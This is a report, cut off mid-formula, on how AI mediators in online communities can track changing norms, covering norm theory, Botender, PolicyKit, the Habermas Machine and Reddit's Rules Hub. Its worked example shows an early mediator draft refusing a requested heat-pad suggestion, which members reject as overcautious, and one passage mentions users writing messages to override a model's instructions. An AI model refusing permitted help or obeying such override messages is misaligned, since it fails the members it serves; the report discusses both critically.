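# Keeping an AI mediator in line with a community's changing norms

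## AI mediators, communities and what a norm is

An AI mediator is an AI system that takes part in a group conversation on behalf of the whole group rather than any one member. In an online community, it may answer newcomers' questions, summarise long threads, calm disputes and remind people of the rules. To do this acceptably, it has to follow the community's norms, which are the standards of conduct that members expect of one another and back with approval or sanctions. Norms change, usually without an announcement, so behaviour that suited a group in January can annoy it by June. Computer science can help work out how a mediator could keep up with these changes and whose behaviour should count as evidence of them, but much of the groundwork comes from philosophy, economics and law.

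In this report, an online community is a space where members gather around a shared identity and a set of norms, as defined in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026). A platform only provides the infrastructure for gathering. By this definition, the members of OpenAI's developer forum are a community, but the users of ChatGPT are not.

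A fictional support forum for people with chronic pain has 400 members, of whom 40 are active in any given week. Ten of those 40 are regulars who give half of all the reactions (the likes, hearts and thanks under other people's posts). The other 30 give the rest, so a regular reacts, on average, three times as often as one of the other 30 does. The remaining 360 members neither post nor react that week.

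### Mediator, moderator, assistant

A moderator decides whether other people's posts stay up. Much of the AI in online communities does this work. Reddit's AutoModerator, for instance, filters content, enforces rules and catches spam. In *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration*, Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2025) object that removing a post rarely addresses the disagreement behind it, and that moderation tends to come only after the damage is visible. Mediation comes from the law of dispute resolution, where a neutral third party helps people reach a voluntary agreement but cannot impose one.

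Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, divide the mediator's job into judgment, which means working out which claims in a quarrel are unfair and where it escalated, and steering, which means writing a message to calm it down. They tested twelve language models on 737 heated Reddit threads. In a further test, a small language model played the quarrelling users instead of real people. The mediators' messages softened the simulated users' tone, reducing toxic wording and exclamation marks, but hardly changed the measure of argumentativeness.

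A personal assistant differs from a mediator in whom it serves. If a member of the pain forum privately asks an assistant for a blunt reply to somebody who annoyed her, the assistant can help her write it. A mediator that gets the same request in the thread has to consider the other person and everybody else reading. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that a chatbot also has to moderate the content it produces itself. Keeping a mediator in line with changing norms is a problem of this kind, because it primarily concerns the mediator's own conduct and involves the members' conduct only so far as the mediator comments on it.

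### What a mediator needs to know about a group

Most earlier AI mediation systems worked from what people said in the discussion and which side they took. Cho and colleagues think this is too little information for a community with a history. Their framework adds to it, on the hypothesis that a mediator needs three kinds of information: content (the topic and the claims), culture (the group's shared goals, norms and expectations) and people (the participants' experience, roles and relationships).

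Suppose two members of the pain forum argue about coming off opioids. The content is what each of them claims about tapering. The culture includes an understanding that members may describe what they did with their own medicines but should not tell others what to do with theirs. As for the people, one of the two went through a bad withdrawal last year, and the regulars remember it. Anyone who doesn't know both the culture and the people would take the sharp reply she got for plain rudeness.

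The mediator gathers this information, processes it, explains where the discussion stands, and helps the group make progress. These four actions form two alternating cycles, each starting from the outcome of the one before. In one, the mediator gathers and processes information to explain the current state of the discussion ("you both think the taper was too fast; you disagree about whether to say so to a newcomer"). In the other, it does so to help the group move forward, perhaps by proposing a wording both people could accept. Every reply to the mediator can therefore bring new information about the culture, including evidence that the mediator has misjudged it. The framework has no rule for when such a correction should outweigh the information gathered earlier.

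The evidence for the framework is early. In a study of 14 Wikipedia editors, Cho and colleagues had each editor read a real dispute while thinking aloud, write a summary of it, and then review an AI summary of the same dispute. From the editors' accounts, they identified 13 elements that mattered for understanding a dispute, including usernames, the evaluation of sources and rule violations. The AI summaries often missed the elements specific to Wikipedia, which supports the claim that a generic reading of the content leaves something out. The interviews did not test whether a mediator with better cultural information would also mediate better.

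### Expectations and sanctions

Norms are the part of culture that a mediator can most obviously get wrong. Two useful accounts of norms have opposite starting points.

In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Bicchieri defines social norms by people's expectations. A social norm exists in a population when enough people know of a rule for a type of situation and prefer to follow it if they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that others may punish or reward them. People stop complying when they lose these expectations. On the pain forum, a member is following a norm if she answers bad news with sympathy because everyone does and because she thinks the others would want her to. She would stop if she came to believe that people had tired of sympathy.

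A norm of this kind can change while everyone's private preferences stay the same, and it can persist even though most people privately dislike it. In the early 1970s, landlords in Oregon all told interviewers that they would rent to an unmarried couple, but estimated that only half of other landlords would. A survey of the landlords' own preferences would have been a poor guide to what they thought other landlords accepted.

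In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue that a legal order can exist without a state to enforce it when ordinary people punish wrongdoers by withdrawing cooperation or damaging their reputations. In their basic model, two buyers deal separately with one seller. A boycott by one buyer is too weak to deter the seller from cheating, so both have to join in, even though only one of them has been harmed. They need a shared scheme that classifies the same acts as wrong, and each needs a reason to accept the loss from boycotting. Each has that reason because, by punishing, a buyer shows that the arrangement still holds. If one buyer lets a wrong pass, the other infers that the arrangement has lapsed, and the seller is no longer deterred. The result is an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone.

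Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to norms in general in *Reading the Room*, which tests whether language models can pick up a group's norms from interaction. They treat norms as equilibria that members maintain by sanctioning violations. They also stress that a sanction usually carries little information, since online communities often enforce their norms by removing or ignoring a post without explaining why.

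Bicchieri's account allows for norms that nobody enforces. On the other account, sanctions hold a norm in place, so a standard that no one would ever defend is hardly a norm. The two accounts therefore call for different evidence from a mediator. It can observe sanctions, but only after somebody has broken the norm. People's expectations exist before any breach, but they can't be observed, and the direct way to learn them is to ask.

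Here, a sanction is any response that leaves someone worse off for breaking a norm, from silence or downvotes up to removal. Leibo and colleagues use the term more widely, for any utterance or action that conveys approval or disapproval, including a mild reminder of how to behave. They add that much of a sanction's effect is on bystanders, who learn from it what the group accepts. By their definition, an AI mediator sanctions a member whenever it reminds them of a norm, and everyone in the thread sees it. If the mediator keeps reminding people of a norm they were abandoning, it may prolong the norm and then take its own reminders as part of the evidence that the norm is in force.

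They also reserve "norm" for patterns that hold among strangers, and treat the customs of friends and families separately, as products of a shared history. The pain forum is somewhere between the two, since most of its 400 members are strangers to one another but the 10 regulars may have been talking for years. If two regulars tease each other about their scans, that is a custom between friends, and they would take the same teasing differently from a newcomer or a mediator.

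### Rules, preferences, styles and habits

A written rule is a norm, or an attempt at one, that the community has put into words, and it can differ from the community's practice. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, note that even a numerical speed limit does not settle whether a driver did wrong, since visibility and children nearby also count. The pain forum might have a pinned rule against medical advice, yet members recommend heat pads to each other every day and nobody minds. The norm is then narrower than the rule, perhaps something like "no advice about prescription drugs". A mediator that enforced the pinned rule literally would object to advice the community accepts.

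Preferences belong to individuals. One member may hate emoji and say so often, but this is only a preference unless others expect people to avoid emoji. A style is a shared way of doing something that nobody enforces. If most posts on the forum are short and lower-case, and a long, well-punctuated one gets the same kind of answers, then brevity is a style. It resembles what Leibo and colleagues call a convention, a pattern that people repeat because of precedent, such as saying "hello" when they pick up the phone. A convention is also a norm only if people approve of keeping it or disapprove of breaking it. Habits don't depend even on precedent. Bicchieri gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people would do whatever their neighbours did. Similarly, several regulars may post at five in the morning because pain wakes them then, without anyone expecting other members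 to do the same.

The main difference between a norm and these lookalikes is how others respond to someone who does otherwise. But many norms are prohibitions, and when nobody in a group ever does a certain thing, an observer cannot tell whether the group forbids it or whether it has not occurred to anyone. In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, language models copied members' incidental quirks along with the norm.

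A mediator cannot sort norms from habits by asking which ones are useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish important rules, where one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else, from what they call silly rules, where it does not. Their example comes from ethnographers' work on the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine. An AI system that learned arrow-making from them and kept only the steps that help an arrow fly would drop most of these practices. But the others mock one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. The village's response to him is better evidence of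 whether these practices are norms than their usefulness is, and the Awá themselves do not consider them silly.

The same paper suggests why groups have such rules. In its simulations, 100 agents interact in pairs. Some agents punish violations, but nobody knows how many, and each agent stays in the group only while membership looks worthwhile. A dispute over a silly rule leaves the victim no worse off, but it shows the others whether one more bystander is willing to punish. When upholding silly rules was a small burden, groups with many of them were better at surviving a false alarm about enforcement. They also broke up faster when enforcement really had collapsed, which is the sensible response in this model. When the burden was larger, the groups with the most silly rules fell apart quickly. A later paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020),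 applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

These agents are too simple to show how a real forum behaves. Still, the argument gives a mediator reason to respect customs that look pointless. If members of the pain forum put a weather word, such as "storm" or "drizzle", in the title of any thread about a bad day, and pointedly ask newcomers to add one, then using a weather word is a norm, and a mediator that left it out as decoration would be breaking that norm.

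### One message in two groups

A member of the pain forum writes, "The injection didn't work. They say there is nothing else to try." Replies to news like this usually open with sympathy. The last person who opened with a list of clinics got almost no response, apart from one reply saying that nobody had asked. In a second fictional group, where patients help one another prepare for appointments, members go straight to the next step. Someone who offers only a hug gets no reply, and the conversation moves on to the consultant's letter.

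A mediator with no information about either group would presumably answer both in the same way and be wrong in one of them. To apply the expectations test, it needs to find out what members do after bad news and what they think others want from them. To apply the sanctions test, it needs to find out what happened to the person who did something else. Here both tests point to comfort in one group and a practical step in the other.

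Small changes make the case harder. Suppose the member on the pain forum adds, "Has anyone found something that helped?" Norms apply to types of situation, and this is now a different type, so practical suggestions no longer violate the norm. Or suppose that nobody on the forum has ever answered bad news with advice. The mediator then has no sanction to observe, and past replies are no better evidence of a norm of comfort than of kind people doing what came naturally. The mediator, or whoever runs it, would have to ask the members whether such a norm exists.

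Asking members about a norm requires deciding which members to ask. Bicchieri defines a norm relative to a population, and requires a "sufficiently large" part of it to hold the right expectations. The 10 regulars might all expect comfort first, and so might most of the 40 members who are active that week. But the 360 quiet members include many who came for practical help and never saw any. The forum's norm can therefore differ depending on which members are counted.

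### Three speeds of adjustment

A mediator can adjust to its group at three speeds, and "real time" may refer to any of them.

Within a thread, the AI mediator responds to what people write. If someone writes "no suggestions tonight, please", its next message contains none. This change doesn't carry over to the next thread.

Over days, a person or an automatic procedure can edit the mediator's written instructions or stored examples. These are part of the norm record, which is everything the mediator uses to apply the group's norms. A new line such as "after bad news, offer sympathy before anything practical" affects every later thread. Members can read the line, argue about it and delete it.

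Over months, developers can retrain the model on the group's conversations. This changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights are also part of the norm record, but no member can look up the norm about bad news in them. To undo a change, developers have to go back to an older version or train the model again.

Slower changes to the mediator have wider effects and are harder to inspect, so they should require more evidence. One person's request is enough reason to hold back advice in her own thread, but it is a weak reason to give the mediator a standing instruction and an even weaker reason to retrain it. Retraining alone would also be too slow for many changes, since Wynn and colleagues note that norms can emerge and shift within a single episode of repeated interaction. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute therefore argues for AI systems that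 decide in the moment, in response to the group they are in. This requires what the essay calls normative competence, the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours, and adjust later actions to match.

This differs from the usual aim of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers usually collect people's judgments of sample answers, or write down a set of principles, and train the model towards them. Zent and colleagues criticise the "assumed staticity" of collecting preferences once, because people revise their preferences as they come to understand a system and its setting. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, goes further and argues that a norm is not a piece of data to store in a model, because it exists only in the continuing behaviour of a group. Her example is how quickly mask-wearing norms changed during the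 COVID pandemic. Written principles do allow for some change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that people can audit and revise them, and that a set which favours judgment over fixed rules should, in principle, cope better with new circumstances. But a model with good judgment still needs information about what this particular group currently expects. It also shouldn't follow every signal of change, because, as Hadfield stresses, groups depend on people being confident that what was acceptable yesterday is acceptable today. Somebody who posts bad news on the pain forum at three in the morning needs to be able to count on the kind of answer that others got last week.

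## Norms that members write down

The most direct way to give an AI mediator a norm is to write it down. A language model follows instructions in ordinary language, so a member of the pain forum who wants sympathy before advice can say so in a sentence, without knowing how to program. The sentence then becomes part of the norm record.

Until recently, few members could shape a bot in this way. Most communities took their bots from outside developers, who offered few settings and didn't know the group. Where only a few members could program, they decided how the bot behaved. On Wikipedia, for example, technically skilled patrollers built bots to undo vandalism, but the bots also put off new contributors. Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Botender* and present a system that lets ordinary members write a bot's instructions together. The system runs on Discord, a chat platform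 where each community has its own server.

### From a proposal to a working instruction

A member who wants the bot to behave differently opens a proposal with a title and a short description of the change, and can add a first draft of a task. Each task has a trigger, which is when the bot should act, and an action, which is what it should do. In one server that tested Botender, members used their own sense of humour in a small mediation task. When someone used angry or aggressive language, the bot was to behave like an old-time cowboy calming his horse.

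When someone posts a message, a language model compares it with each task's trigger. If one matches, a second model writes a reply following that task's action. The task's name appears with the reply, so a member who dislikes what the bot wrote knows which instruction to change.

Before anyone votes on the proposal, Botender generates test cases. A test case is an invented message in one of the server's channels, together with the reply that the bot would give under the new wording. Three separate chains of prompts produce them, each looking for a common mistake:

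- Vague wording. Members and the model may understand a phrase like "inappropriate language" differently, and members may differ among themselves.
- Narrow wording. A list of banned words misses related words and catches harmless uses of the listed ones.
- Harm to the community. A bot that enforces a norm too strictly may discourage people from taking part.

In each chain, a model picks out a doubtful phrase and writes a message to expose the problem. The bot answers the message, and another model checks whether the answer illustrates the problem. A final step selects the five cases most likely to make members think again.

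Kuo and colleagues compare this to reflective equilibrium, a method the philosopher John Rawls proposed for ethics. People adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. Cases that fit the principle perfectly are of little use for this compared with cases where people's judgment goes against it or where people disagree.

Members give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and Botender saves every case that receives a vote. The proposal page shows how many cases have a majority in favour, a majority against or a tie, and it links to a discussion thread on Discord. Members can also edit the wording, but to save an edit they must rerun all the saved cases and vote on at least one. Rerunning the cases, which software engineers call regression testing, shows whether the new wording has broken something that used to work.

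By default, a proposal needs three upvotes, and each voter must judge a saved case before voting. Any participant can then deploy the change to the live bot. A community can set a different threshold, and its administrators decide which members may take part.

### Revising "no unsolicited medical advice"

Suppose the pain forum wants its mediator to follow the rule "no unsolicited medical advice", and 12 members work on it. They start with a trigger, "when a member posts about pain or treatment", and an action, "reply kindly and give no unsolicited medical advice".

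In the first test case, a member has not slept for three nights because of her back and asks whether anyone has found something that helps. The mediator sympathises and adds that it cannot give medical advice. Nine of the 12 vote against this reply. They point out that the member did ask, and that nobody on the forum counts a heat pad as medical advice. Both "unsolicited" and "medical advice" were too vague.

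The second draft allows comfort measures when a member asks for suggestions and rules out any suggestion about starting, stopping or changing a medicine. The sleepless member now gets a reply about heat and pillows, and 11 people like it.

The new wording also brings a new test case, in which a member writes that she stopped her tablets on Sunday and can't stop shaking. She says she wants no advice and only needed to tell someone. As instructed, the mediator offers only sympathy. Six members vote for this reply because they think the mediator should respect her request. The other six vote against it because they worry that stopping some medicines suddenly is dangerous, and that nobody else may be awake at three in the morning to tell her so. All the members had supported the original rule without noticing that they disagreed about this.

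They agree that the mediator may point someone towards urgent help but may not discuss treatment. The third draft therefore has it mention urgent care whenever symptoms might need it. The mediator now handles the new case correctly, but it also sends the sleepless member from the old case to urgent care, so a fourth draft narrows the exception.

| Draft | Reply to the sleepless member, who asks for help | Reply to the shaking member, who wants no advice |
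|---|---|---|
| 1. No unsolicited medical advice | Declines to suggest anything (3 for, 9 against) | Not yet tested |
| 2. Comfort measures on request, nothing about medicines | Suggests heat and pillows (11 for, 1 against) | Offers sympathy only (6 for, 6 against) |
| 3. As before, plus urgent care for any symptom that might need it | Sends her to urgent care (2 for, 10 against) | Mentions urgent care once (10 for, 2 against) |
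| 4. As before, but urgent care only for emergencies and sudden symptoms after a change in medicine | Suggests heat and pillows (11 for, 1 against) | Mentions urgent care once (10 for, 2 against) |

The finished action might read: "Begin with sympathy. Make practical suggestions only if the member asks for them, and keep to comfort measures such as heat or rest. Never suggest starting, stopping or changing a medicine. If a post describes signs of an emergency, or sudden new symptoms after a change in medicine, tell the member once that they may need urgent care and where to get it, even if they don't want advice."

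Whether advice is unsolicited depends on what the member wrote earlier, but the published version of Botender processes one message at a time, with only the channel name as context. If the sleepless member asks for ideas and then posts "the heat pad did nothing", the bot would process the second message without her request. Participants in the field study also wanted the bot to take whole conversations into account, which is close to a minimum requirement for a mediator.

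The saved cases could also create extra work when the norm changes. If the forum later welcomes talk about medicines, a correct new wording will look like a mistake when tested against the old votes. Members would then have to vote again on the old cases as well as on the rule. Kuo and colleagues accept that a community's past objectives may no longer match its current ones, but earlier votes remain the standard in their regression tests until somebody changes them.

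### What the Botender studies found

Kuo and colleagues first tested the generated cases in an online survey of 90 people with experience of online groups. Each person read one of nine bot instructions and two unlabeled sets of five test cases, one from Botender and one from a simpler generator that wrote relevant cases without looking for weaknesses. Participants rated how far each case revealed ways to improve the instructions, and Botender's cases averaged 4.1 against 3.5. They also rated whether people might disagree about the bot's reply, and the averages were 3.9 and 3.2. The differences for single cases were small, but most participants chose Botender's set as the more revealing when they compared whole sets.

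The survey supports the claim that deliberately searching for weak wording works better than using ordinary examples. It is weaker evidence about disagreement, because participants were guessing whether other people would disagree, and they would never have to deal with the bots.

In the field study, 31 people in six Discord servers used Botender for five days. The servers ranged from a group of five friends to a student organisation with 429 members, and included a research lab and the fans of an indie band. Participants created 137 proposals, saved 800 test cases and deployed 69 tasks. On average, they rated their agreement that the bot reflected their community's needs, norms and culture at 6.10 out of 7. They also found the test cases helpful for revealing improvements (6.31) and, less so, for bringing out differences of opinion (5.45).

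The participants' comments show that members of two groups changed or settled their view of a rule when they could see what following it would look like as well as discuss its wording. One group had a proposal for a "gaslighting" bot, presumably as a joke, and members hesitated to approve it when they saw that its replies mostly dismissed people's feelings. Another group was unsure about a task that referred to religion, and accepted it after the test replies turned out to be respectful.

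Some of the numbers partly reflect the study's design. Each participant received $100 and had to create or edit at least one proposal a day, and each group had to deploy at least three tasks. Four of the six groups went well beyond that minimum, deploying between 10 and 18 tasks, while the other two deployed four. The 800 saved cases are harder to interpret, because participants had to vote on a case before they could save an edit, and voting on a generated case saves it. For the same reason, the fact that 95% of the saved cases came from the algorithm is weaker evidence that generated cases were useful. A better sign of the cases' usefulness is that participants gave specific cases as the reason for 59% of their edits, and general issues for 37%.

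The score of 6.10 comes from people rating a bot they had designed themselves. In the student organisation, the raters were 6 of the 429 members, so the score doesn't show how the other 423 liked the bot. The default threshold of three upvotes would have let fewer than 1% of that server's members change the bot for everyone. A five-day study also can't show norms evolving. The participants wrote down norms they already had, and the study doesn't show whether they would have kept the written versions up to date.

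Several participants expected the bot to learn from their votes automatically, and one was surprised that it didn't. Kuo and colleagues advise against full automation. They would have the system suggest new wording based on the votes, and members could accept, change or ignore the suggestion. This keeps the norm record readable, but the record falls behind if members lose interest in maintaining it.

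### Rules for changing the rules

A threshold of three upvotes is itself a rule, and someone has to be able to change it. *PolicyKit* (Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein, 2020) lets a community also change the procedure it uses to change rules. The software draws on political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that in successful communities, the people affected by the rules can help change them.

PolicyKit separates everyday actions, such as posting a message or renaming a channel, from constitutional actions, such as appointing a moderator or changing a rule. For either type, members can write a policy, a short program that decides whether the action goes ahead. One policy sends every proposed channel name to a jury of three random members, who have two days to approve it by majority vote. A policy on constitutional actions might require a two-thirds vote for any new rule.

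A new community starts with a single policy that requires a majority for every constitutional action, including replacing the policy itself. Members could therefore vote by majority to adopt a two-thirds rule or add a quorum of ten voters, and later changes would have to meet the new standard. Members of the pain forum could classify every edit to the mediator's instructions as a constitutional action, but they would then have to decide what counts as a majority. A majority of all 400 members is 201 people, about five times as many as are active in a week. If they instead required a majority of those voting, with a quorum of ten, six regulars could be enough.

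Zhang and colleagues also designed PolicyKit to log every action, its outcome and the policy that decided it, and to let members reverse an action that went through in error. Members can also run a new policy on trial, which logs what it would have decided without affecting the community. Similarly, a mediator could spend a week drafting replies under a new instruction without posting them, so that members could read the drafts before voting on the instruction.

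The main obstacle is that members have to write PolicyKit's policies in Python, which again favours the few who can program. Guidelines that do not fit into code, such as "assume good intentions", go into a separate document. Members can vote on changes to this document, but PolicyKit cannot enforce it. A language model can at least attempt to apply such guidelines, so it seems natural to combine the two approaches, using Botender's plain language to describe what the mediator should do and PolicyKit's procedures to determine who may change that description. An administrator would still have to install the software, and could remove it.

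### Finding words that members can accept

Botender starts from somebody's draft, which may already favour one side if the community is divided. Two other systems start at an earlier stage.

*PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a web-based tool for writing a community's rules. Several of Botender's designers also worked on it. Members describe concrete cases by hand, and others vote on whether the conduct in each case should be allowed, regardless of the current rules. Members then use the votes to criticise and revise the rules. On the pain forum, a case might be "a member tells a newcomer to halve her dose". Voters don't have to consider how a model would interpret a sentence, because they are judging only what people may do. In Botender, members vote on a bot's reply, so a thumbs down can mean that the norm is wrong or that the model misunderstood it.

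*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) presents the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts a statement a whole group might support. Each person in a small group privately writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several candidate statements from these opinions, and another model predicts how each person would rank them. A voting procedure combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The participants then write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system uses them to draft a revised one.

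In experiments with 5,734 participants in total, mostly on political questions in the United Kingdom, group members preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals. Members also agreed more with one another after the process. The preference is modest, since 50% would have meant no difference, but a system that does about as well as a person could draft statements much more often than most communities could find someone to write one.

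For the pain forum, 12 private opinions about unsolicited advice might produce a statement such as "we comfort first and suggest second, and we leave medicines to doctors". This is a reasonable norm, but the mediator could not have used it to decide what to do for the shaking member. The statement would still need to be checked against test cases. The process could also hide the disagreement that the tie vote exposed, because people with different cases in mind can all support the same general sentence.

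### Reddit's Rules Hub

The largest of these deployments by far is on Reddit, where volunteer moderators run each community. On 5 August 2026, Reddit announced wider access to Rules Hub, a tool in which a language model judges whether posts and comments violate the intent of a community's rules. The older tool, AutoModerator, mostly looks for particular words and patterns. Rules Hub is meant to use context to handle cases that a keyword filter gets wrong (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*).

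Moderators write the rules, choose which ones the tool should enforce, and decide for each whether a suspected violation is sent to their queue, filtered or removed immediately. In its announcement, quoted in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026), Reddit also promises previews before a rule takes effect and logs of how it performs. Moderators can test a rule on older posts, so they too revise their wording against cases, although these cases come from the community's past and not from a search for weak points.

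Reddit had tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities by August. That was less than 1% of the platform's communities, which The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) puts at over 100,000. New communities now get the tool automatically. Reddit has said it is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities, and that it will leave their current enforcement in place until moderators have helped test a replacement.

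The changelogs in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026) record that Reddit widened access to Rules Hub again from 9 September, to communities that had never set up AutoModerator and to moderators who had signed up for early access. Reddit also improved the underlying model so that Rules Hub could handle some rules it couldn't before. According to the changelog, some rules that had been off might now come on, and Reddit would contact the affected communities first. In those communities, the improved model could change which rules were in force even if no member had edited them.

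Rules Hub may have considerable gaps in coverage. In *Reddit mods*, Ray and Scott quote a moderator who complained that it could enforce only two of a community's eight rules, and a Reddit executive who conceded that it was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator. Their newsletter is weak evidence because it appears to be partly machine-written, but the September update confirms that the tool could not handle some rules.

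Rules Hub moderates what members post and has no instructions for how an AI system should itself behave in a conversation. Its scale is still relevant because its language model, like a mediator's, has to work out what a short rule means in a particular community. A mediator would have to apply that judgment to its own drafts. It would also need rules that hardly make sense for a moderator, such as when to stay out of an argument. Only moderators write the rules in Rules Hub, so if the pain forum used it, the other members would depend on the moderators to notice that a norm had changed.

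### Why a prompt is not governance

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that a community does not govern an AI system merely by putting its rules into a prompt, the text that a model receives as its instructions. They report no experiment, and their argument is about moderation, but most of it applies equally to mediators. Case-based revision of the kind Botender uses addresses some of their points much better than others.

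They first object that instructions are unreliable, because a model may misapply a rule and users can write messages designed to override its instructions. Test cases help because members judge the bot's behaviour rather than the wording of its instructions. But five cases are a small sample, and a model may answer the same message differently tomorrow. Botender's three chains of prompts check for accidental mistakes in wording, not for attacks. Neumann and colleagues recommend testing how sensitive a model's behaviour is to changes in the prompt. On the pain forum, members could run the shaking member's message twenty times, in several phrasings, before trusting the exception for urgent care.

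A community's instructions are also only one layer of the prompt. The company that develops the model sets instructions with higher priority, and the businesses that build on it may add their own, so even a rule that members write as absolute may conflict with another layer. Because replies come from the whole system, including the layers that members cannot see, test cases can reveal such a conflict but cannot resolve it. If the forum voted to let its mediator discuss doses and the developer had forbidden it, members would keep seeing bad replies, whatever they wrote.

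The same dependence causes trouble over time, because identical instructions can produce different conduct after a provider replaces the model. Rerunning the saved cases would be a good way to detect such changes. In the workflow that Kuo and colleagues describe, the cases run again when a member edits a task. A mediator's operators should also run them whenever the model changes.

Volunteer moderators learn their community's norms by applying them, discussing hard cases and answering complaints. Neumann and colleagues expect that if a model does this work, the community will lose knowledge it needs to write good rules. Botender gives some of this work back to the community. The 12 people who argued about the shaking member probably understood their rule better afterwards than if one administrator had written it. Still, judging an invented message is easier than dealing with a real person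 who is upset, and members who never vote learn nothing from the process. Reddit is trying to train moderators more directly, with a new onboarding and training system (PiunikaWeb, 2026). This training matters more as automatic tools take over the routine cases that moderators used to learn from.

Neumann and colleagues warn that communities will reword their rules to suit the machine, until changes in their norms depend partly on what the technology can handle. Case-based revision may make this worse. The forum's rule grew from four words to almost seventy, largely to keep a model from misreading it. Members probably wouldn't remember the long version, and a newcomer might find it cold. The forum could keep a short rule for people and a longer instruction for the mediator that anyone can read. The test cases would connect the two, since members can judge whether a reply fits the rule without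 reading the instruction. It would also help to vote on the norm before the wording, as in *PolicyCraft*, so that no one gives up a norm just because the current model applies it badly.

Changing language causes a related difficulty. A model learns from past text, and Neumann and colleagues say its decisions reflect past language, not how a community uses words now. If members of the pain forum title a thread "storm" to announce a bad day, a model may well start talking about the weather. A member who notices this can easily correct it by adding the thread as a test case and explaining the word in the instruction. But the algorithm that generates cases looks for problems in the instruction's wording, so it will not bring up a word that the instruction never mentions. Members have to supply such cases themselves, and in the field study they rarely did.

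Testing a model on more cases does not make it accountable. Neumann and colleagues argue that people must be able to contest and appeal decisions, and that a model should only assist human decisions because it cannot take responsibility. This argument is strong for removals. A mediator can't remove anyone, but it can embarrass a grieving member in front of everyone, and she then needs someone to complain to. She could use Botender's label on each reply and PolicyKit's log to find out which instruction led to the reply and who approved it. A person would still have to read her complaint, answer it and decide whether to change the instruction.

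## Norms inferred from how members behave

The pain forum now has a careful instruction about medical advice, but its members have never written down most of what they expect of one another. They have no rule about offering sympathy first when someone shares bad news, or about how to answer someone who only wants company. People learn these norms by reading the forum for a while. A mediator could try to learn them the same way, from acceptance signals such as upvotes, replies and posts that stay up.

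### What written rules leave out

Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, collected the norms of five Reddit communities for people recovering from opioid use. The communities had 42 written rules in total. The researchers set aside rules about images, requests for support and who may join, then grouped the rest into six categories, including respecting anonymity, not promoting a business and not telling people what dose to take.

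To find the unwritten norms, the researchers compared the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each of 50 posts and asked why members might have preferred one to the other. They also searched 61 earlier articles on online health communities. Both methods revealed norms that the written rules didn't cover, such as acknowledging someone's struggle, giving hope, sharing one's own experience and not burying a distressed person in information. Most of the written rules are about what not to post, which is what a moderator needs to know. Because a mediator writes replies, it has more need of the unwritten norms, which are mostly about what makes a reply good. Even for removals, stated rules rarely capture all the criteria that Reddit's moderators use, according to *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025).

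Members could write more down, but some of what they like may be hard to put into words. To test for this, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, used 2.8 million texts, from short stories to software patches, that people had voted on, accepted or given prizes. They predicted those judgments with two models. One used only scores on explicit criteria, which were either computer checks or written descriptions that a language model applied. The other also learned from the texts themselves, and it predicted better in every field, even after the researchers allowed for criteria they had failed to find. Its advantage was largest for community votes and tended to grow with the number of people judging.

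Spangher and colleagues do not go so far as to call the difference they found tacit knowledge, and findings about short stories may not apply to forum replies. Still, votes are among a forum's most plentiful signals of its norms, so even a longer rulebook would probably miss some of what they reflect.

### From accepted replies to a trained model

In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) propose a way to train a model on a community's norms without asking anyone to state them. They reason that the replies a community accepts in a given situation resemble one another, so a new reply that is similar to many of them probably fits the community's norms.

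Inferring norms from behaviour requires a measure of what members accept. Gerard and Volkova use upvotes and discussion depth on Reddit, and replies and retweets on Twitter. *VASTU* (2026), which found that language models struggle to recognise what a community values, uses stricter cut-offs. It treats a comment as approved if its score is above the 95th percentile for that community and as unpopular if it is below the 70th, and it ignores the rest. This gives a cleaner signal but leaves out a good deal of ordinary conversation.

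Next, a language model turns every post and every accepted reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The numbers work like coordinates, so texts with similar meanings are close together. When someone writes a new post, the method finds the 150 earlier posts closest to it and collects their accepted replies. For a post about a failed injection, it would collect replies to other failed treatments, not congratulations on a good scan.

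The method then scores each candidate reply by its kernel density, which measures how crowded the space around it is with accepted replies. Up to a constant, the score is

$$\log p(x \mid h, c) = \log \frac{1}{|B(h)|} \sum_{j \in B(h)} K_\sigma(x, x_j)$$

Here $c$ is the community, $h$ is the new post with any conversation before it, and $x$ is the embedding of the candidate reply. The density $p(x \mid h, c)$ is high when the community often accepts replies like $x$ in situations like $h$. $B(h)$ is the set of nearest earlier posts, $|B(h)|$ is their number (150), and $x_j$ is the embedding of the accepted reply to post $j$. The kernel $K_\sigma$ turns the distance between two replies into a closeness between 0 and 1:

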